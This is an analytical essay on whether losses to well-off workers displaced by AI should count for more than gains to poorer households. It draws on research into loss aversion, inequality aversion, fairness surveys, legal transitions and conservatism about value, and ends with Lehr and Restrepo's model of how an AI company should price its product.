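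| Inequality aversion (η) | Break-even λ in the main case | Verdict with λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | Blocked |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | Allowed, narrowly |
| 1 | 4.8 | Allowed |
| 1.3 (HM Treasury) | 7.7 | Allowed |
| 2 | 22.9 | Allowed |
| 3 | 107 | Allowed |

With λ = 2, the planner blocks the change only if η is below about 0.44. With λ = 1.3, the lowest of the pooled estimates, η must be below about 0.17. At the loss weights psychologists measure, therefore, only a planner who cares little about the difference between $20,000 and $120,000 would protect the well-off worker.

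As the worker's income falls from $120,000 to $80,000, it averages about 4.8 times the households' income, and the break-even λ is close to 4.8 raised to the power η. The same approximation works for other losers, as long as the dollars gained equal the dollars lost. At the Treasury's η of 1.3, a λ of 2 changes the verdict only if the losers have between one and 1.7 times the winners' income. A call-centre agent on $25,000 whose lost pay becomes a saving for customers on $20,000 is in that range, but a programmer on $120,000 is far above it. If the losers are poorer than the winners, the change already fails without λ. So the weight is most likely to change the verdict when the losers are near the middle or bottom of the income scale, and they are not the people this debate is usually about.

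A planner who counts all dollars equally but doubles losses would reject a tax that moved $40,000 from the shareholder on $500,000 to the 40 households, because the weighted loss of $80,000 exceeds the $40,000 gain. Few people who want to protect the worker would also want to reject that tax.

### Whose weight it is

λ could stand for two things. Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko (2015), in *Reference Points and Redistributive Preferences*, point out that loss aversion may sit inside each person's utility, or it may belong to the planner, who gives losers extra weight whatever they feel.

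If the extra weight on losses is part of people's utility, the evidence on feelings applies, and the weight should shrink as the worker gets used to $80,000. The life-satisfaction estimates behind the households' advantage of 2.2 under Layard and Oparina's weights already count a fall in income as about two and a half times as bad as an equal rise is good. Doubling the worker's loss on top of that would count the same pain twice and cut the advantage to 1.1.

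When the extra weight on losses is part of the planner's objective, as in Corden's rule, it doesn't fade as workers adapt, and no survey can refute it. But laboratory estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ can't support it either, so the planner needs some other reason for it.

### Protection that needs no starting point

Someone who worries about sacrificing one person for others might not need to give losses extra weight. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) start with two people on equal incomes and ask how much one may lose to make the other arbitrarily rich, if total welfare must stay the same.

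With η of 1 or less, the answer is everything. Above 1, the second person always keeps a fixed share of the original income:

protected share = 2^(1 ÷ (1 − η))

That is a half at η = 2 and about 70 percent at η = 3. Fleurbaey and Zambrano think the lower values common in applied work are hard to defend, since they would let one person lose everything for the sake of a billionaire. They also cite surveys in which people's answers implied much higher values, averaging 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. An η of 3 sounds extreme when described as a willingness to take $8 from someone to give $1 to a person half as rich, but moderate when described as a limit on sacrifice, so the wording of the question probably affects the answer.

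In the variant with the shareholder, an η of 2 gives the worker strong protection. No gain to the shareholder, however large, could justify cutting the worker's pay below about $96,800, which rules out the fall to $80,000. But the worker has almost no protection against the households, whose 40 gains of $1,000 would justify cutting the worker's pay to about $9,700, less than half of what each household has. High inequality aversion protects people in the middle from losses that benefit those above them, but not from losses that benefit a large number of people below them. If the worker has a claim against the households, it must rest on something other than inequality aversion.

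### Ranking policies without choosing λ

Researchers disagree about λ, so it helps to know when its exact value makes no difference. In *Loss Aversion and the Welfare Ranking of Policy Interventions*, Firpo, Galvao and colleagues (2020) worked out when one policy beats another for everyone who weighs losses at least as heavily as gains, looking only at the changes each policy causes. Policy A beats policy B if, for every size of change, no more people lose at least that much under A than under B, and the number who gain at least that much minus the number who lose at least that much is at least as high under A.

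Take 100 workers. Under policy A, 10 of them gain $1,000 and nobody loses. Under policy B, 20 gain $1,000 and 10 lose $1,000. Winners outnumber losers by 10 under both policies, but A has fewer losers, so A ranks higher for any λ above 1. If 25 people gained under B, the method could not rank the two, because planners with λ below 1.5 would choose B and those with λ above 1.5 would choose A.

Firpo and colleagues' criterion has an obvious gap, since it ignores how rich anyone is. Suppose one policy takes $5,000 from someone on $100,000 and gives it to someone on $20,000, and another does the reverse. Each produces one gain and one loss of $5,000, so the criterion treats the two policies the same.

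Kobus and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier method, fill the gap by scoring each person on two numbers, the final income z and the change x:

W = average of v(x, z) over everyone

They never specify v exactly. They require that gains help and losses hurt, that a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps, and that an extra dollar matters less at higher incomes. They also prefer large gains to go to people with low incomes and large losses to fall on people with high ones. One policy ranks above another if it does better for every v that meets these conditions and some more technical ones. In the example, the policy that gives to the person on $20,000 now ranks higher.

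Agreement across all the possible weights is hard to reach because the conditions allow any λ, however large. As a result, no change that makes even one person worse off can rank above leaving things alone. In the numerical case, leaving things alone doesn't rank above the change either, because 40 people gain and only one loses. The method leaves that case undecided, much as the Pareto test would. It is more useful for comparing two ways of introducing AI that both have losers.

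Kobus and colleagues applied this approach to a welfare experiment in Connecticut. In 1996 the state randomly assigned 4,803 low-income households with children to either Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) or its replacement, Jobs First, which paid more generously but had a strict time limit. An earlier evaluation of final incomes had found that Jobs First left most households better off, though some did badly after reaching the time limit.

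Counting income changes as well as income levels reversed the conclusion. Kobus and colleagues compared each household's average income after the experiment with its income before, when everyone was on AFDC. Small losses were more common under Jobs First, and its advantages went mostly to households with higher incomes and large gains. On all six versions of their criterion, they rejected the hypothesis that Jobs First was the better programme, with p-values of 0.02 or less. They never rejected the hypothesis that AFDC was better, though this does not confirm it.

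The result is meant as an illustration, and it doesn't test whether losses to well-off workers should count for more than gains to the poor. Households with less than about $2,300 a quarter also ended up with more under AFDC, so concern for losers and concern for the poor were both reasons to prefer AFDC. The two concerns conflict when AI shifts income from well-off workers to the poor.

### What people do when they act as planners

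The coin-flip experiment, in which participants could move money from a person with $15 to a person with $5, is the most direct evidence on whether ordinary people give extra weight to other people's losses. *Reference points and redistributive preferences* (Charité, Fisman and colleagues, 2022) reports all ten sessions, with about 2,200 participants in the main analysis. Participants moved about a fifth less money when the recipients already knew their initial amounts.

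Most of the difference came from a rise in the share of participants who moved nothing, from 12 to 25 percent. Hardly anyone chose an amount between nothing and the $5 that makes the two people equal. The rule with λ fits this pattern poorly. With logarithmic utility and λ = 2, a planner would move about $1.70, stopping when the richer person has twice as much as the poorer one. Participants seem to have followed a cruder rule, either making the two equal or leaving people with what they had been told was theirs.

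The effect held when participants knew their choice might be carried out with real money. It was smaller, and only marginally significant, when the recipients had heard from the start that their amounts might change. A similar experiment by Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden found no effect in the United States and at most a small one in Norway. Charité and colleagues attribute this to its design, in which the recipients knew that a third person could redistribute their earnings, and were paid only some days later. If they are right, onlookers protect an income less when its owner had reason to doubt it would last, and many office workers now have such doubts.

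It is unclear whether participants were projecting their own dislike of losses. In the 2015 version of the paper, nearly the whole effect came from people who took risks to avoid losses. The 2022 version, which has more data, reports no stronger effect among more loss-averse participants. It also reports doubt that its measures of loss aversion capture any single trait.

In a second experiment in the 2015 paper, Charité and colleagues asked participants what share of a sales manager's salary should go to income tax. The manager's salary had doubled to $250,000 because a larger company took over the firm. Some participants read that this had happened in the current year, and others that it had happened five years earlier. People chose about 28 percent for the newly rich manager and 1.7 points less for the one who had been rich for five years. That difference is about $4,250 a year on that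 salary, and more than half the gap between the rates chosen by supporters of Barack Obama and those of Mitt Romney.

Participants may have been responding to a more settled reference point, picturing a mortgage and school fees, or thinking that five years in the job had earned the manager some claim to the money. When the money came from a lottery, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers call these results only suggestive.

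### The answer depends on where one starts

A loss-weighted ranking of outcomes depends on which outcome already exists, and a ranking should not. Take a planner who counts every dollar equally and sets λ = 2. Moving from the world without AI to the world with it costs the worker $40,000, which counts as $80,000, against gains of $40,000 to the households, so the planner refuses. If AI has already arrived, going back would give the worker $40,000 and take $1,000 from each household. The households' losses now count as $80,000 against the worker's gain of $40,000, so the planner refuses that move too. With λ = 2, the planner refuses both moves whenever the gain in utility from AI is between half and twice the loss.

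Members of the public behave the same way. In June 2004, Freund and Özden asked each of 303 visitors to the Mall in Washington one of three questions. In every question, a tariff raised the price of a product from $30 to $40.

| What the tariff would do | Share in favour |
| --- | --- |
| A new tariff prevents a 10% pay cut in the industry | 60% |
| A new tariff brings a 10% pay rise | 37% |
| An existing tariff stays, and its removal would mean a 10% pay cut | 61% |

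The last two rows compare the same two worlds, one with the tariff and one without. Most people would not introduce the tariff, and most would not remove it if it were already in place.

A defender of loss weights can say that this is less damaging than it looks. Every change that passes the test also raises the plain sum of utility, because the gains have to exceed the losses by some margin. A society that follows the rule can therefore get stuck, but it can't return to a state it has left. It can also get unstuck by judging reforms together. Suppose one reform gives a nurse $15,000 and costs a driver $10,000, and another does the opposite. If λ = 2 and a dollar is worth the same to both people, the planner rejects each reform alone and accepts the two together, since both people end up $5,000 ahead. But the answer then depends arbitrarily on who draws up the package.

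A more complete reply is to fix the reference point permanently. If the planner always measures losses from the incomes people would have had without AI, the world without AI scores better than the world with it from either starting point, so the ranking no longer reverses. This baseline also covers the 23-year-old who never got the job. But nobody observes these incomes, and after 20 years nobody could say with any confidence what a given person would have earned. Income on a fixed date is easier to observe, but it leaves out everyone who had not started work by then.

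### Equal incomes, unequal weights

Two workers both earn $80,000. One has always earned that, and the other earned $120,000 until AI lowered the price of their skills. With logarithmic utility and λ = 2, a planner would value giving $1,000 to the second worker twice as highly as giving it to the first. The planner would also give it to the second worker rather than to a nurse who has always earned $50,000, and would be indifferent only if the alternative were someone who had always earned about $40,000.

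Tax economists have debated a related idea, horizontal equity, the principle that the tax system should treat equals equally. Incomes before a reform are sometimes used as the standard. Kobus and colleagues note that critics, including Louis Kaplow, have attacked the special role this gives to the status quo.

If λ describes feelings, it is fair to weight the two workers differently, because one of them is worse off while suffering from the fall in income. The difference in weight will fade as the suffering does. If λ is the planner's own weight, the two are equally well off and the planner still favors one of them, so the reason has to be how the second worker came to have the $120,000.

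The unequal weights can also harm people who never had much. Charité and colleagues recall that when Gunnar Myrdal studied American race relations in the 1940s, white Southerners told him in private that Black people were used to living on little and so needed less. A loss weight does not imply that conclusion, but it does count a comfortable person's loss for more than an equal gain to someone who has always been poor. It also makes social mobility look bad, because a poor adult who grew up rich would count for more than a rich adult who grew up poor.

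### Getting there first

Suppose AI creates $40,000 of new income that could go to either of two consultants, who each earn $80,000. A planner with logarithmic utility who decides before anyone has the money would split it evenly, leaving both with $100,000. If one consultant already has all of it, their incomes are $120,000 and $80,000, and a planner who weights losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) moves nothing. The consultant who got the money first therefore ends up with $20,000 more than under the even split. With λ = 1.3, the planner would move only about $7,000.

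People who expect losses to count for more have a reason to secure income early, so that it counts as established. Smith suspects that conservative welfare functions help keep farm subsidies and generous public pensions in place, and that they do a lot of damage by entrenching vested interests. He is not wholly against the idea, since his plan for open borders tries to leave nobody worse off.

Protecting only incomes that people have held for a long time would discourage the grab, and participants in the tax experiment leaned towards this approach. But it would also favour whoever was established before AI arrived. Charité and colleagues conclude instead that if new incomes become reference points over time, a planner who respects reference points should redistribute sooner, before the newly rich get used to their gains. On that reasoning, the same weight that protects the worker's old salary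 is a reason to tax the shareholder's new $40,000 in the first year rather than the tenth.

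## Moral arguments for protecting what people already have

Some arguments for protecting well-off workers would still apply if their losses no longer hurt, because these arguments depend on premises about what people may rightly keep and who has a duty to protect it.

### Trusting rules that later change

The philosopher John Rawls used the term "legitimate expectations" for what people can claim after doing what just institutions said they would reward. For example, a teacher who has paid into a state pension for thirty years can claim it, whatever anyone thinks teachers deserve. Writers on law and politics have extended the idea to changes in the rules. People train, borrow and settle down because of rules they have good reason to trust, and they cannot get back the years they spent. On this view, a government that changes the rules owes them protection or compensation, even if the change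 is good.

Coal workers who lose their jobs because of climate laws are the standard example. Eisenberg (2019), in *Just Transitions*, defends helping them as a way to ease the burden of "publicly-driven displacement" on people who depend heavily on one industry, especially a hazardous one. Eisenberg likens the principle to estoppel, the legal rule that stops someone from going back on something others have relied on. It also resembles the compensation a state owes when it takes private property.

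The argument fits the worker in the numerical case less well. No law set the $120,000 salary, and the worker lost it because clients found something cheaper. Governments did encourage people to enter the field, but that was not a promise about what they would earn. In 2016, for example, the Obama administration announced Computer Science for All, a plan to teach computing throughout American schooling. Workers have a stronger claim where the state controls entry to their profession. If a country has made notaries train for years and then lets software do their work, it has changed a rule that they had to rely on.

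Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, objects that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like any other uncertainty. Markets normally determine how much people protect themselves against risk and how much incentive they keep to prepare for it, and Kaplow thinks markets would usually do this better than government relief. Adler (2003) explains in *Legal Transitions* that relief weakens people's incentive to anticipate change, and that insurance can cover the risk instead.

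Suppose a student can choose between a safe career that pays $105,000 and a risky one that pays $120,000 but has an even chance of falling to $80,000. The safe career is the better choice because the risky one pays $100,000 on average. But if the government promises to make up any fall in pay, the student will choose the risky career. Taxpayers will then spend an average of $20,000 a year to attract someone into work that is worth less.

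This objection is strong against a permanent guarantee for people choosing a career now, but weaker against helping someone who trained in the 1990s and could not have foreseen language models. Paying that person cannot change a choice made thirty years ago, although it may lead younger workers to expect the same treatment. Workers also can't easily protect themselves against the decline of their profession, because private insurance for it hardly exists and most people have only one career, whereas an investor can own shares in many companies.

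Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* also gives an economic argument for protecting people who followed the old rules. Suppose the law required factories to remove 80 percent of their soot and now requires 90 percent. A new factory buys one filter and removes 90 percent. An existing factory has to buy a second filter to remove only another 10 percent, so it may be better to let it keep the old one. Shavell concludes that rules should change less often than they would if past compliance didn't matter. By the same reasoning, the legal profession could exempt a 62-year-old lawyer from a new requirement for AI training. The reason would be to save society a cost, not to recognise any right of the lawyer's.

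Green (2019) argues in *Who should get what when governments change the rules* that all the main theories of legal transitions are inadequate. Most either protect people fully, by compensating them or letting them continue under the old rules, or give them no protection. Green instead weighs reasons of wellbeing and fairness, which vary in strength and can favour either the old arrangement or the reform. This approach usually supports giving people the time and means to adapt. A later article, *Legal transitions without legitimate expectations* (Green, 2020), gives up the concept of legitimate expectations, as its title indicates.

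Under this approach, the worker might get early notice and help with retraining, but not $40,000 a year until retirement. A miner with no savings and no other employer nearby would get more help, because adapting is harder for them.

### Harming someone or competing with them

Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to benefit them. If introducing AI harms the worker, and holding it back only fails to benefit the 40 households, then the worker's loss has extra weight, regardless of how much it hurts.

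This distinction may itself be a form of loss aversion. Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, examined a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. In one version, a rescuer can save either five drowning people or one person drowning elsewhere, and most people think it is fine to save the five. In the other, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road, and most people think that is wrong, even though saving the five leaves one person dead in both versions.

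Horowitz uses prospect theory to explain why people judge the two cases differently. The one drowning person is already close to death, so failing to save them looks like a missed gain, whereas the person on the road would otherwise have lived, so their death looks like a loss. If people weigh losses more heavily than gains, they will judge the cases differently even if there is no moral difference between killing and letting die.

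An experiment by Kahneman and Tversky makes this suspicion plausible. They told participants that a disease was likely to kill 600 people, then offered two groups the same options in different words. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72 percent chose the certain option. The other group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78 percent chose the gamble.

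The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that gains and losses describe how people end up, while harming and allowing harm describe how someone brought about that outcome. As Colombo (2018) recounts in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, Kamm argues that the disease kills people in both versions, so every option merely allows deaths, and that people would see this under either wording if they thought carefully. To make a strong case that the distinction between harming and allowing harm is only loss aversion, Horowitz would need two cases with identical gains and losses, one involving harm and the other only a failure to prevent it, that people judge alike. Such pairs are very hard to construct. Dreisbach, in *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory*, also argues that prospect theory has not proved better at explaining moral judgements.

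Colombo accepts that the two distinctions differ, but doubts that careful thought always reveals which actions are harms. Perhaps the phrase "400 people will die" made participants feel that they would be causing the deaths. This doubt matters for AI because "the company took away her livelihood" and "her clients found a cheaper supplier" can describe the same event.

Kamm's own test is whether an action imposes on someone's body or possessions. A developer who sells a cheaper service imposes on neither. Clients may spend their money as they like, and the worker never owned their future custom. By this test the developer is competing, like a human rival who moves to town and charges less. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* that people who lose out in overcrowded professions have no right to be spared the disappointment unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

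Even if the worker's loss is a harm, that does not show that causing it was wrong. Someone might object that Kamm's test is too narrow, since the developer's actions left the worker $40,000 a year worse off, which is what most people mean by harm. But if every loss from competition wronged the loser, the worker would have wronged the candidates who did not get the job, and a programmer would have wronged the clerks whose work the programmer's software replaced.

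The test gives a different answer if the developer trained its model on the worker's code or drawings without permission. The worker can then plausibly say that the developer took something that belonged to them, though people disagree about whether training on a work amounts to taking it. This claim is for payment for the use of the work and doesn't depend on how far the worker's income has fallen, so an illustrator who never earned more than $20,000 could make it too.

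### When the public finds a pay cut unfair

Economic research on fairness has concentrated on how firms treat their staff and customers. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in 1984 and 1985 telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked them to judge the actions of imaginary firms. Each version of a question went to a different sample of roughly 100 to 200 people.

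| What the firm does | Share who call it unfair |
| --- | --- |
| Cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour because others will now work for less | 83% |
| Pays a replacement $7 after the employee leaves | 27% |
| Switches from house painting to landscaping, where pay is lower, and cuts its assistants' pay from $9 to $7 | 37% |
| Cuts pay by 5% while making money | 77% |
| Cuts pay by 5% while losing money | 32% |
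| Cuts pay by 7% when there is no inflation | 62% |
| Raises pay by 5% when inflation is 12% | 22% |

Kahneman and colleagues call the pattern "dual entitlement", meaning that employees are entitled to the terms they are used to and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. So a firm may not cut pay just to earn more, but it may do so to avoid a loss.

Under these rules, a profitable company acts unfairly if it cuts a programmer's pay because AI has made programmers easier to replace, but a company losing customers to a rival with AI may make the same cut. A translation agency that moves its staff from translating to correcting machine translations, at a lower rate, resembles the painter who took up landscaping, and a majority might accept that. The rules don't protect new recruits, since nearly three-quarters of respondents accepted the lower wage for the replacement. American firms have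 behaved much as these respondents would want, by hiring fewer young people and leaving the base pay of existing staff alone.

Opinions about fairness do not settle what is fair. Kahneman and colleagues claim no moral authority for the rules, and say that people accept a familiar wage because it is normal, "not necessarily because it is just". An unfair arrangement can become the accepted standard once people get used to it. In the last two rows of the table, people object to a pay cut but accept a raise that leaves staff about equally badly off after inflation. Respondents also gave little weight to poverty. Three-quarters thought it acceptable for a landlord to pass on higher costs to a tenant on a fixed income, even if the tenant would have to move.

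The reply is that an unwritten understanding between an employer and its staff can bind them both. Staff may accept modest rises in good years because they trust the firm not to cut their pay when jobs are scarce. The economist Arthur Okun called this an "invisible handshake". A firm that breaks such an understanding treats its staff badly, whatever the public thinks. But AI developers and households that buy cheaper services are not party to it, and freelancers usually have no such understanding with anyone. The understanding may oblige a profitable firm to share its savings from AI with its staff, but it gives no reason to count the households' gains for less.

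Respondents in the surveys also gave customers little claim to those savings. When a factory's costs fell by $20 a table, 53 percent thought it acceptable to leave the price unchanged. In the numerical case, many respondents might therefore protect the worker's pay but let the shareholder keep the $40,000 if the saving had come from somewhere else.

### Keeping things because they are valuable

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a conservative bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. They can also value it because of its place in their own lives. Cohen also thinks that people should accept some things as given and not try to reshape everything. If Cohen is right, people have a reason to regret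 the destruction of a good thing even when its replacement is better.

The clearest examples come from love. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more, but no parent would think the new children make up for the loss. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses the story to explain Cohen's principle that people have some reason to save a valuable thing even if something slightly better would replace it. The principle also applies to works of art, cultures and institutions such as the University of Oxford.

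Cohen's principle doesn't fit a salary, because nobody values the particular $40,000 a worker used to earn over any other $40,000. Nebel describes a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost. Many people would see no reason to stay on the left just because Britain already drives there, and the same seems true of a pay level. The principle better suits a craft such as literary translation, or a town that grew up around one trade, which may have value that a cheaper and equally good service would not preserve.

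A person's sense of who they are could also count. Nebel discusses Erin, who failed as a dancer, became a painter, and then learns that she could succeed at dancing after all. If she goes back, she may lose something valuable, her idea of herself as a painter. Nebel thinks this could be a very weak reason to keep painting. Similarly, a worker could have some reason to regret no longer being a programmer, without having a strong claim that others should pay to prevent it.

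Under this principle, someone may keep a good thing when a better one is available, which makes the world less valuable and may leave poor households worse off. Cohen's reply, as described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other*, would be that the bias toward keeping existing things is not absolute, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, suggests that the bias exists because people become attached to things in their lives and find it painful to break these attachments. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the argument depend again on how much a loss hurts.

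### Testing a preference for the way things are

A preference for existing arrangements may also be a mistake. Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check in *The Reversal Test*. Someone who thinks that both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad needs to explain why its present value is better than anything slightly above or below it. Without an explanation, they probably favour the present value just because it is the present one. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for debates about raising human intelligence, but it can apply to any quantity that varies continuously.

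In the numerical case, AI moves $40,000 from the worker to the 40 households. Hardly anyone would welcome a change in the opposite direction, which raised the worker's pay from $120,000 to $160,000 and cost each household $1,000. Someone who objects to the first change and would not welcome the second has to explain why $120,000 is the right salary for this work, when a slightly different market would have set another.

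Transition costs, such as the difficulty of paying a mortgage taken out on the old salary, are a legitimate reason to protect existing incomes. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of reason, but point out that transition costs arise once, while the benefits of a change can be permanent. Like the worker's fading disappointment, these costs are a better reason to slow the fall in pay than to prevent it.

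They also devised the Double Reversal Test, which takes these costs into account. Suppose a shortage of programmers is about to raise the worker's pay to $160,000 and each household's costs by $1,000. AI can cancel both effects, so people use it, and pay and costs stay the same. Years later the shortage ends. If people keep using AI, the worker's pay will fall to $80,000 and the households will save $1,000 each. Anyone who thinks the AI should not be switched off to prevent this has good reason to accept AI in the original case too, because the outcome is the same.

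Someone who wants to protect the worker could consistently say yes. Bostrom and Ord suspect that their tests change fewer minds about economic policy, perhaps because people have more experience of economic change than of changes to human nature. The tests also cover only consequences, so they do not apply to claims based on promises or property.

Nebel partly defends preferring what exists. If Cohen is right, people have a reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, and they would not have that reason if it had never existed. A preference based on this reason can pass the reversal test. Loss aversion then has some moral justification, because losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one. But Nebel stresses that other reasons may outweigh this one, and that keeping things as they are can preserve injustice. To use this defence, the worker would have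 to show that the old pay was part of something worth preserving.

### Pay that rests on scarcity or luck

All these arguments are weaker if the worker never had a right to a $120,000 salary. Money the worker has already earned honestly belongs to the worker. But the price of the worker's future work depends on how many people can do it and how much others want it done, and the worker never controlled either.

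Part of a high salary may also reflect scarcity alone. Someone who would have done the job for $90,000 but earns $120,000 because few people have the skill receives $30,000 a year in what economists call rent. If the skill is scarce because the profession limits training places, claiming a right to the rent amounts to claiming that the profession may keep excluding people.

Training is a better basis for a claim, but only until the extra pay has covered its cost. Suppose a worker's training cost $220,000 in fees and lost earnings, and raised their pay from $80,000 to $120,000 a year. Ignoring tax and interest, the extra $40,000 a year repays the training in five and a half years. A worker who loses the extra pay after two years has lost most of the investment, while one who loses it after fifteen has recovered the investment more than twice over, though they have probably also taken out a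 bigger mortgage. On this reasoning, recent graduates have a stronger claim than established staff, but respondents in the fairness surveys and the usual forms of job protection favour established staff.

The objection that high pay is a matter of luck is weaker than it seems. Rawls thought nobody deserves their natural talents, so a talent for programming that happened to pay well in 2020 gives no special right to high pay. But the shareholder in the variant did nothing special to earn the $40,000, and the households did nothing to earn their cheaper services. If luck cancels the worker's claim, it cancels theirs too, which leaves the question of who needs the money most.

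### Which workers can use these arguments

Most of these arguments apply to poor workers as well as rich ones, but the people who owe something differ.

| Basis of the claim | Who would owe something | A call-centre agent whose job goes to AI | A 23-year-old whom no firm has hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in public rules | The government | Covered if the state promoted or regulated the work | Covered if the state pushed them into the training |
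| Harm to a person's property | The AI developer | Covered if the developer used the agent's own work without permission | Covered on the same condition |
| An understanding at work | The employer | Covered in a lasting job | Not covered |
| The value of a craft or community | Society as a whole | Covered where a community has grown up around the work | Hardly covered |
| Unrecovered cost of training | The government, if anyone | Covered, usually for a small sum | Strongly covered |

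Only the claim to a high salary as such is limited to people who were well off. Professionals make that kind of claim when they ask for full compensation for a fall from $120,000, or for rules that keep newcomers and software out so that their fees stay high. People with any income can make the other claims, but higher earners receive more if compensation is proportional to losses. If it covered half of lost earnings, a worker who lost a third of a $120,000 salary would get $20,000 a year, and an agent who lost an entire $8,000 salary would get $4,000. Paying for a year of living costs and retraining, as Green's approach would allow, could give both about the same amount, which would be worth far more to the agent.

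## How loss-weighting would change the price and pace of AI deployment

The price a company sets for its AI determines how much work the AI does and how far pay falls for people who do the same work. Giving extra weight to losses could therefore change that price. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out the right price for a company that values profit, public welfare and stable wages. They conclude that such a company should usually charge less for AI than one that wants only profit, even though this lowers workers' pay further. Restrepo sits on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which sells AI, and discloses this in the paper. The conclusion suits AI companies because it counts against taxing AI, but following it would reduce their profits.

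### From Lerner's rule to a rule with several aims

In the model, one company has a monopoly on an AI that can do the work of an occupation. Customers can't tell the AI's work from a person's, so both sell at the same price, and cutting the AI's price also cuts workers' pay.

If the company sells a little more, it earns a margin on the extra units but has to lower the price of everything it sells. A company that wants only profit expands until the two effects balance. Economists call the result Lerner's rule:

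(P − MC)/P = 1/ε

P is the price, MC is the marginal cost (what one more unit costs to produce), and ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If ε is 4, a quarter of the price is margin. A company with other aims also considers what the extra units do to customers and workers, which changes the rule to

(P − MC)/P = M/ε

With M = 1 the company maximises profit, and with M = 0 it sells at cost. For an occupation whose workers are all alike,

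M = 1 − μ + μ × g × (n/q) + s × (n/q) ÷ w̄

The 1 represents the profit motive, and μ (mu) is the value, in dollars of profit, that the company puts on a dollar for the average household. μ has a minus sign because a higher price mostly moves money from customers to the company, so a company that values customers' money gains less from charging more.

The term with g covers distribution. It is positive if these workers are poor, so that a dollar for them matters more than a dollar for the average household, and negative if they are rich. The amount of work people do is n, and the amount the AI does is q.

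The last term is the incentive to avoid wage falls. Its size depends on the stability weight s and on w̄, the workers' previous pay. Dividing by w̄ means the company counts each loss as a share of that pay. This is related to Corden's rule, which Lehr and Restrepo cite. They also suggest that workers may be especially averse to wage losses, or that a company may want to avoid discontent.

Both concerns about workers shrink as the AI spreads, because n/q falls. In the calibrated version, 1 percent more AI lowers pay by at most a third of a percent, however much AI is already in use. The benefit to customers and the company from the same 1 percent increase grows with the amount in use.

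### The prices, and what they do to pay

Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations. In each one, they imagined an AI that does the work at half the cost of labour. They assumed that 4 percent of the workers move to other jobs each year, so half have left after about 17 years. They set μ at 0.5, so the company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for the public. With their stability weight, it would also give up $1 of profit to raise the wages of the average displaced worker by $2.

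The table shows the markup over marginal cost when the AI first arrives. The pay columns follow from the model's assumptions, since new pay is half the old pay plus the markup.

| Who sets the price | Markup, low-paid jobs | Markup, high-paid jobs | Pay that was $30,000 | Pay that was $120,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company that wants only profit | 32% | 32% | $19,800 | $79,200 |
| Company that also values access | 15% | 15% | $17,300 | $69,000 |
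| Company with all the aims | 33% | 15% | $20,000 | $69,000 |
| Planner who values welfare and stability equally | 7% | under 1% | $16,100 | under $60,600 |

An ordinary monopolist would cut the $120,000 worker's pay to about $79,000, almost exactly the same fall as in the numerical case. A company that wanted to widen access would charge less, which would cut pay by another $10,000. Lehr and Restrepo recommend the lower price because customers gain much more than workers lose. For every $100 that customers used to spend on the work, lowering the markup from 32 to 15 percent gives customers about $36 and costs workers $8.50 and the company about $8. The workers' loss would have to count about 3.4 times as much as the customers' gain to reverse the recommendation.

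A company that balances only profit and stability charges a markup of more than 32 percent at first, especially where its AI replaces low-paid workers. As workers leave, the stability motive fades and the AI loses its competitors. The profit-seeking company's markup therefore rises to 50 percent in the long run, while the markup of the company with all the aims settles at 20 percent.

### Cashiers and economists

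In the calibration, a company's concern about inequality gives it little reason to hold back AI that replaces cashiers. It raises the markup in the lowest-paid jobs by only 0.1 percentage points. Cashiers are in one of the worst-paid 5 percent of occupations, but their households range from the very poorest to the 70th percentile of income, with an average at the 42nd. Low-paid people often live with someone who earns more. Many of the poorest households have no earnings at all, so higher wages for cashiers don't reach them, while cheaper services might. An extra dollar of pay in the lowest-paid jobs is worth only about one cent more than a dollar given to the average household.

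Income is more closely tied to occupation at the top. The average economist lives in a household at the 90th percentile of income, and a dollar paid in the best-paid jobs is worth about 12 cents less than the average dollar. AI that replaces these workers takes income from rich households and lowers prices for everyone, so a company that gives priority to the poor sells more of it. The effect is small, with a markup of 14 percent instead of 15. If a planner put no weight on stability, the same reasoning would justify selling AI for top jobs at about half a percent below cost.

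These distributional weights are mild. Lehr and Restrepo took them from an estimate of the values implicit in American taxes, under which the company would give up $1 of profit if the poorest households gained $1.90 or the richest gained $3. A dollar for the poorest therefore counts about 1.6 times as much as one for the richest. Under HM Treasury's η of 1.3, a dollar counts about ten times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $120,000. When Lehr and Restrepo made their weights ten times stronger, the markup on AI for top jobs halved and its output rose by a fifth, but the markup at the bottom rose by only one percentage point. Their test is extreme, because with weights that strong, a dollar paid to someone in a top job counts as a small harm.

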